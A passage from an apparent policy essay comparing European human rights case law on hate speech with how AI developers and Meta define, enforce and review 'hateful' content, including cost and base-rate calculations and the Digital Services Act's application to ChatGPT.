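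Something similar happened in St Petersburg after two men attacked the office of an LGBTI organisation in 2013 and shot a person who later applied to the Court several times with a pneumatic gun. In an interview about the attack, Vitaly Milonov, a member of the city's legislature, called gay people "sickos and perverts" and defended kicking those who marched. One expert found that he had incited people to act against homosexuals. Investigators relied instead on experts who denied that homosexuals were a social group, and refused to pursue a case against him. Prosecutors overturned the refusal several times, but the investigators repeated it word for word.

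In September 2014 Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that "social group" could cover people of a particular sexual orientation. The St Petersburg courts still upheld the refusal the following year. They added that nobody could prove Milonov's intent because he had not known that the journalist would publish his words, although he had told the investigator that he assumed the interview would appear online.

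Police officers thus counted as a vulnerable group, while gay people did not. A fixed list would have prevented this only if whoever wrote it had wanted to. A government that writes its own list can leave gay people off, as the EU's Framework Decision does, and include the police. This is also a problem for a common core with local additions, even if countries may only add to the core, because every addition to a hate category also restricts speech. Terentyev's conviction depended on one such addition. The core would need a minimum list that no country may shorten and a limit on what a country may add to it.

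Even a law with a respectable purpose can serve the same end. Russia, like Germany, bans Nazi symbols, and a Russian court jailed Grigoriy Severin for 12 days over drawings that used swastikas to compare his government's methods with those of the Nazis. He won at the European Court of Human Rights, where his complaint was one of 24 decided in *Case of Gritsevich and Others v. Russia* on 22 January 2026.

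Twitter and Meta won in the same judgment. Russia's communications regulator had ordered them to remove posts about protests in support of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and its orders went beyond the web addresses that prosecutors had specified. When the companies did not comply, a Moscow court fined Twitter a total of 27.9 million roubles and Meta 70 million in 2021. Three judges unanimously found that Russia had violated Article 10. The posts were political speech, not hate speech. The Court's reasoning is brief because it followed a July 2025 judgment about similar fines on Google, which found that the restrictions had no legitimate aim and were disproportionate, according to PILA's *ECHR Finds Russia Violated Google's Right to Freedom of Expression* (2025). *Violation of Big Tech's free speech rights by Russia* (McGonagle, 2025) describes platforms' own freedom of expression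 as an emerging theme in the case-law. The Convention may therefore protect a company that refuses a repressive local order.

Developers face such pressure too. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, citing Semafor, reports that OpenAI has been working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version of ChatGPT whose content restrictions fit Emirati law and values. Even a well-meant safety test can end up applying a bad law. Pluralis counts an answer as unsafe if it encourages acts that are illegal under the country's law. Pakistan and Bangladesh both criminalise gay sex, so on a literal reading, friendly advice to a gay couple there could fail the test.

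### Who would supervise a developer's local policies?

The Court addresses the danger of repression by supervising how states use their margin. In *Nepomnyashchiy* it accepted that Russia could choose its own legal instruments and did not require it to name sexual orientation in the Criminal Code, though it thought this might help. But it also looked at the effect of Russia's reading of the law, which denied that gay people were a social group and so left gay people without the law's protection. The authorities had given no persuasive reasons for that denial. The Court found discrimination and awarded each of the three remaining applicants 7,500 euros.

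This supervision was slow. The judgment came 15 years after the governor's interview, and Twitter and Meta waited more than four years. By then Russia had left the Convention, so the Court could rule only on events before 16 September 2022. Even so, the applicants could complain to judges Russia did not control, and those judges published their reasons.

No comparable body supervises a developer's local policies. OpenAI has promised to respect its red lines, but it also interprets them, and it may be negotiating with the government that wants an exception. National courts and regulators can supervise a company if they are independent, but the danger is smallest in countries where they are. MLCommons' regional partners know the local context, but some of them are government bodies, and MLCommons asks them to help build a test, not to hear complaints. The people a local policy fails to protect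 are often not the developer's customers.

An outside reviewer would need to see each local policy, hear from both speakers and targets, and be able to overrule the developer. The reviewer could also run a simple check that the Court can't, by putting "gay people", "Muslims" and "police officers" in turn into a few hundred hostile sentences and comparing the decisions under each local policy. Under the Russian reading of Article 282, the sentences about police officers would count as hate speech and those about gay people would not. The developer would then have to explain the difference, and the reviewer could ask whether the explanation rests on local knowledge, such as what a word means, or only on whom the local authorities prefer to protect.

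## Is an AI developer in the Court's position or the legislator's?

A developer that would like to leave "hateful" undefined can point to the Court, which has judged hate speech for decades without an exhaustive definition. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The Court decides hate speech cases without a fixed definition.
2. Its decisions are acceptable.
3. A developer that decides whether content is hateful does the same kind of work as the Court.
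4. So a developer can also manage without a fixed definition.

The Court has no fixed definition of hate speech, but it can rely on national law to define the offence, as Iceland's did in Lilliendahl's case. Its decisions are open to dispute, since it has required proof of intention in some cases and hardly any in others. Even if they are acceptable, the argument holds only if developers do the same kind of work as the Court, and they mostly don't.

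### Who does which job

Icelandic prosecutors and two courts had established the facts, heard Lilliendahl's side and written down their reasons before the Court saw the case about his comment. The Court also receives few such cases. Mchangama and Alkiviadou found 60 between 1979 and 2020, or fewer than two a year.

| Job | In the Convention system | In an AI developer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The national legislature | The developer |
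| Finding possible breaches | Police and prosecutors, often after a complaint | A classifier that checks every item |
| Establishing the facts | A trial court that hears the speaker | The same classifier, usually from the text alone |
| Deciding the case | National courts, with written reasons | The same classifier, often within a second |
| Hearing an appeal | Higher national courts | The developer, if anyone |
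| Reviewing from outside | The Court | Usually nobody |

A developer therefore does the work of a legislature, a police force and a trial court. OpenAI explains in its EU transparency report for 2024 that it first checks content against its own terms and policies. It considers the law only if the content passes and someone has alleged that it is illegal. All the moderation OpenAI began on its own initiative in the EU that year was based on its terms, so it was enforcing rules it had written.

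The Court demands precision from legislators so that people can foresee how a law will apply and so that it is harder to enforce selectively. Both reasons apply to a developer too. Although a classifier bears no one personal ill will, the company that trains it has interests that could lead to selective enforcement. Barata (2025), in *Legal Approaches to Hate Speech Within the Internet Ecosystem*, lists business models, advertisers, investors and the influence of public authorities among the factors that shape platforms' policies. If a category is vague, a company can give way to such pressure by retraining the classifier without changing the published text.

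A developer comes closer to the Court's position when its customers write the policies. If a newspaper in Reykjavik gives a classifier a written policy to remove certain slurs, the newspaper has supplied the definition. The developer could then just check whether that policy is reasonable, and an open standard would suit that job fairly well.

### Where the comparison with a state breaks down

The Convention binds states, not companies. Barata points out that public authorities can order companies to remove content only if it is illegal, while platforms are free to remove lawful content that breaks their own terms. A company could ban all insults, or all discussion of politics, which no state bound by the Convention could do. Alkiviadou finds this worrying because European law now obliges profit-driven companies to decide what hate speech is, even though human rights law doesn't bind them.

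Breaking an AI developer's rules also has milder consequences than breaking a criminal law. Lilliendahl faced up to two years in prison. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the model's reply, and bans accounts only in very limited circumstances. Someone whose request a chatbot refuses can rephrase it, try another chatbot or write the text unaided. The Court considers how severe a penalty is, so it seems fair to expect less precision from a rule that leads only to refusals. A rule that can make people lose an account they need for work should be clearer.

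Meta's Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that reviews some of the company's content decisions. In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority of the Board warned against comparing a social network's rules too directly with the limits on a state's criminal law. A criminal court investigates in detail after the event, whereas Meta has to act in real time with incomplete information. The majority argued that if Meta waited until violence was imminent, it would be too late to prevent it.

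This is a good argument for letting a company draw a stricter line than a state may, but not for leaving the line unclear. Time pressure arguably makes a clear rule more useful, because a moderator or classifier with a second to decide can't work out what an open standard requires.

Secrecy has one advantage. It makes a filter harder to evade, because people who know exactly which words it blocks can respell them. But a developer can publish the test for what counts as a slur and keep the list of spellings secret.

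### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains the choice between rules and standards in terms of cost. In Kaplow's analysis, the two differ in when the law gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a judge settles the content of a standard afterwards.

A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to research the likely cases and settle them in advance. A standard usually takes more work to apply, because each judge, and each person who wants to obey it, has to work out what it requires. If similar cases come up often, it takes less work overall to settle them once in a rule. If cases are rare and varied, lawmakers may do better to write a standard and leave the work to the judge.

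In symbols, let *W* be the cost of writing and *a* the cost of applying the text once. A rule is cheaper overall when the number of decisions *n* is large enough:

*n* > (*W*rule − *W*standard) / (*a*standard − *a*rule)

Suppose that a detailed hate policy costs €200,000 to write and a one-sentence standard costs €20,000. Each decision takes €0.50 of a human moderator's time under the policy and €2 under the standard. The policy saves €1.50 per decision, so it recovers the extra €180,000 after 120,000 decisions. A service that checked 10 million messages a day would reach that number in about 17 minutes. At fewer than two cases a year, the Court would need more than 60,000 years.

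But no service could pay people to read 10 million messages a day, and using a model instead changes the figures. If the model applied the policy for 0.1 cents a message and the standard for 0.2 cents, because the standard took more reasoning, the policy would pay for itself only after 180 million decisions, or 18 days. If both cost the same to apply, the policy would never pay for itself through savings on decisions. Cheap models therefore weaken the argument that rules are worth writing because they cost less to apply, though at this volume even a small difference per message adds up quickly.

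A standard also burdens the people who have to obey it. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A model could help by warning them before they post. Meta has introduced notices telling users that a post may break its rules, so that they can delete it before the company acts. According to the Oversight Board, users who received a notice during 12 weeks in 2023 deleted the post more than 20% of the time. Someone who gets such a warning may not need a definition for that post, but a warning doesn't help a journalist who is planning a series of articles, or a user who wants to argue that the warning was wrong.

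Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is also less clear when a model applies the standard, because training has largely settled what the standard means before anyone posts. Users then get neither the advance notice a rule gives nor the hearing that usually comes with a standard.

A fixed definition can be detailed. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A developer could settle a dozen exceptions in advance, including one for people who quote an insult to condemn it, and still have a rule. In practice, the classifier must be able to follow those exceptions, and in the *SafePyramid* tests, models often couldn't when a policy contained many of them.

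### Ten million messages a day

Suppose 0.1% of those 10 million messages are hateful, and a classifier catches 95% of the hateful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Hateful messages | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 99,900 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 9,890,100 |

Fewer than 9% of the classifier's flags are correct, even though it sounds accurate, because harmless messages outnumber hateful ones by 999 to 1. A small error rate among the harmless messages therefore produces many false flags. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 9,500.

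People couldn't easily correct this. At one minute per flag, checking a day's flags would take 228 moderators an eight-hour shift without a break. If only 1% of the wrongly flagged users appealed, the developer would receive about 1,000 appeals a day, whereas the Convention system handled 60 cases in four decades.

A second model could recheck the flagged messages, as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner does. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and cleared 95% of the wrong ones, 8,550 correct and 4,995 wrong flags would remain. That is far better, but still leaves about 1.8 million wrong flags a year. These figures hold only if the second model doesn't tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

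The calculation also depends on somebody knowing which 10,000 messages are hateful. Suppose that 20,000 of the others contain mild stereotypes, which the policy neither includes nor excludes, and that the classifier flags 1% of them. The classifier catches 95% of hateful messages if those stereotypes don't count as hateful and about 32% if they do, even though its decisions are the same in both cases. A developer that leaves the category open can't say which figure is right, so it can't tell whether to make the classifier stricter or more lenient.

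Barata quotes the law professor Robert Post, who argues that when speech reaches billions of people, one has to consider the statistical probability of harm rather than whether one statement caused one harm. Legislators already think this way when they set a speed limit, since most people who drive at 55 hurt nobody. But Post adds that no existing legal framework can assess such harm without drastically over-regulating speech.

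### Meta's rules and the Oversight Board

Meta has written rules, and the Oversight Board reviews selected cases under them. The Board has 20 members, according to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta. It can also recommend rule changes, which Meta must respond to but need not accept. Meta pays for the Board and has committed funds through 2028, as Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports.

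The 2025 decision on migration concerned two Facebook posts made before the June 2024 European Parliament elections. In Poland, the far-right alliance Confederation posted a meme in which a Black man walks up behind the prime minister, with text calling the man a "murzyn", a word many Poles consider derogatory. It had about 170,000 views. In Germany, a page posted an apparently AI-generated picture of a blonde woman holding up her hand, with text saying that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta left both posts up, and a majority of the Board overruled it.

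The Board first examined whether Meta's rules were clear, using a test much like the Court's legality requirement. Under this test, a rule must also give moderators enough guidance to limit their discretion. The Board found the hate speech rules clear enough for these two cases, but it objected that Meta had enforced a December 2023 update worldwide for many months while publishing it only in US English.

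The rule on the German post looks precise. It bans accusing immigrants of serious crimes such as rape only if the accusation covers more than half of the group. But the post contained no "all", "most" or "some". Under Meta's unpublished guidance, moderators should leave a post up if they can't tell how much of the group it targets, so Meta left this one up. The majority thought that an unqualified statement about immigrants plainly covers most of them, and recommended reversing the presumption, so that users would have to write "some". A minority objected that this would put an undue burden on users.

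A numerical threshold thus didn't settle the case, and Meta decided it using an instruction that users couldn't read. The Board was lenient in finding no problem of clarity there.

The decision on the Polish post depended on whether "murzyn" is a slur, which Meta defines as a word that inherently creates "an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation". Meta had considered the word in 2023 but left it off its Polish list, because it judged that people had historically used the word neutrally and because it feared blocking similar words by mistake. The majority relied on current dictionaries, advice from the Polish Language Council and the views of Black people in Poland. The minority wanted clearer evidence.

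The majority also told Meta to add the word to the list. If Meta does so, one carefully argued case becomes a rule that software can apply to every later post. This is a sensible way to use case review, although lists also cause mistakes. On the same day, the Board published a case in which Meta had wrongly removed a drag artist's video over a slur the artist had used self-referentially, which the policy allows. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, accepts in the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’* that no rule can capture every way people use the same word.

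The Board had written rules, but its members still had the disagreement that Sottiaux found in Strasbourg. The majority took into account the cumulative effect of many such posts on Facebook, even if no single post incites violence. The minority replied that this idea is so elastic that it removes any need to show causation, and wanted proof that harm was likely and imminent. Both sides referred to the Rabat factors.

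### When the rule-maker changes the rule

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its Hate Speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and loosened it. Schneider (2025) records in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* that the new text allows allegations of "mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta also removed every mention of offline violence that could follow from hate speech. It now allows the claim that most migrants are thieves, because it moved accusations of less serious crime to a part of the policy that doesn't protect migrants. Facebook might today allow Lilliendahl's claim that homosexuality is a deviation, though perhaps not his slurs.

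The Oversight Board responded in April 2025, when it published decisions on 11 cases. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticises Meta for announcing the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess that effect, including on immigrants and LGBTQIA+ people, and to report on it every six months. In its *Multiple Case Decision* on two videos about transgender people, the Board let the posts stay up but objected to the word "transgenderism" in the new policy, because Meta must frame its rules neutrally.

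The Board had no power to suspend the new policy, and none of its 11 outcomes depended on the changes. The Court can't repeal a national law either, but a state has to comply with a judgment against it. Meta only has to reply to the Board's recommendations. It had responded to 326 of them by December 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), but a response can be a refusal. This kind of case review can correct how a company applies its rule to a post, but the company keeps control of the rule.

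### What EU law requires of a chatbot

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users in the EU some rights against a company that restricts their content. The company's duties depend on the type of service it provides. Hosting services store information at a user's request. Online platforms are hosting services that also make this information public, and they have more duties.

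| Article | What the company has to do | Which services it covers | What it probably covers in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | State its restrictions in clear, unambiguous terms and apply them with due regard to fundamental rights | All intermediary services | At least the search function |
| 17 | Give the affected user specific reasons | Hosting services | Custom versions that users build; arguably stored prompts |
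| 20 | Offer a free complaints system that doesn't rely on automation alone | Online platforms, except small ones | Custom versions that users make public |
| 21 | Engage with certified outside dispute bodies, whose decisions don't bind it | Online platforms, except small ones | Custom versions that users make public |

The last column is uncertain because legislators had search engines and social networks in mind when they wrote the Act. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. DW reported that it was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. By January 2027 OpenAI has to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to fundamental rights, among other things. These duties concern the system as a whole and don't give users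 a right to complain when ChatGPT refuses a request.

The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is not yet known whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

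Which parts of ChatGPT count as hosting matters more for the rights of individual users. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that the model's answers don't count, because the user doesn't provide them, but that stored prompts do, because a conversation can't continue without them. It also argues that a custom version of ChatGPT that anyone can find and use meets the definition of an online platform. Other scholars doubt that the Act's definition of hosting fits language models at all.

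Suppose a user builds a custom version of ChatGPT that writes jokes about deaf people, and OpenAI removes it from the public store. On Lorente and Gardhouse's reading, the user is entitled to be given reasons, to complain internally and to go to an outside dispute body. If the same user asks ChatGPT for the jokes directly and it refuses, Articles 17, 20 and 21 probably don't apply, because OpenAI hasn't restricted anything it was hosting.

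Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that handles disputes with social networks, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which more than 3,300 fell within its remit. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that the centre overturned the platform's decision in over three quarters of its rulings. That share isn't the platforms' error rate, because people dispute the decisions they think are wrong, and the centre ruled for the user by default when a platform failed to send the content.

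### What a developer would need before leaving a category open

The Court can use an open standard because other institutions limit the damage from vagueness. A developer that wants to leave part of a hate category open would need some substitute for those institutions.

The developer would first have to record its reasons, so that someone could check which facts decided a case. A policy-reading classifier can write reasons for every decision, but those reasons may not be what produced the label. Users don't necessarily see any reasons. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, says only that the company "may" notify users with details and reasons when it acts against them.

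Published precedents would show users how the developer had interpreted the open part of its policy. The Oversight Board publishes full decisions, including the minority's objections. The examples in OpenAI's Model Spec are illustrations, not rulings on real users' content. According to the website No AI Lockout, Anthropic publishes figures on account appeals and OpenAI has no comparable public table. Such figures can show how often a company reverses its decisions, but not how it defines "hateful". Chats are private, so a developer would have to disguise the facts of real cases or publish invented variations on them.

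Users would also need to be able to appeal to a person who can change the decision. OpenAI accepts appeals by email, and a member of staff reviews appeals against account terminations. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that users can challenge "certain" moderation decisions under Article 20, but doesn't specify which. The targets of hateful text are in a weaker position because they usually don't know that a chatbot has written it until someone publishes it.

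Finally, someone outside the company would have to review a sample of the decisions. Meta has the Oversight Board for its social networks, and the Board already deals with AI-generated content posted there. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board ordered Meta to remove a deepfake because it contained hate speech against refugees. Members of the Board argue in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* that AI companies, including Anthropic, should do more to govern themselves, though the members have an interest in saying so. By July 2026, no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

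No developer could provide all this for every message that a classifier flags. Account bans are a more realistic place to start, because they are rarer than refusals and affect the user more. On 2 December 2026, the Oversight Board announced in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) that it would examine Meta's disabling of an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture.
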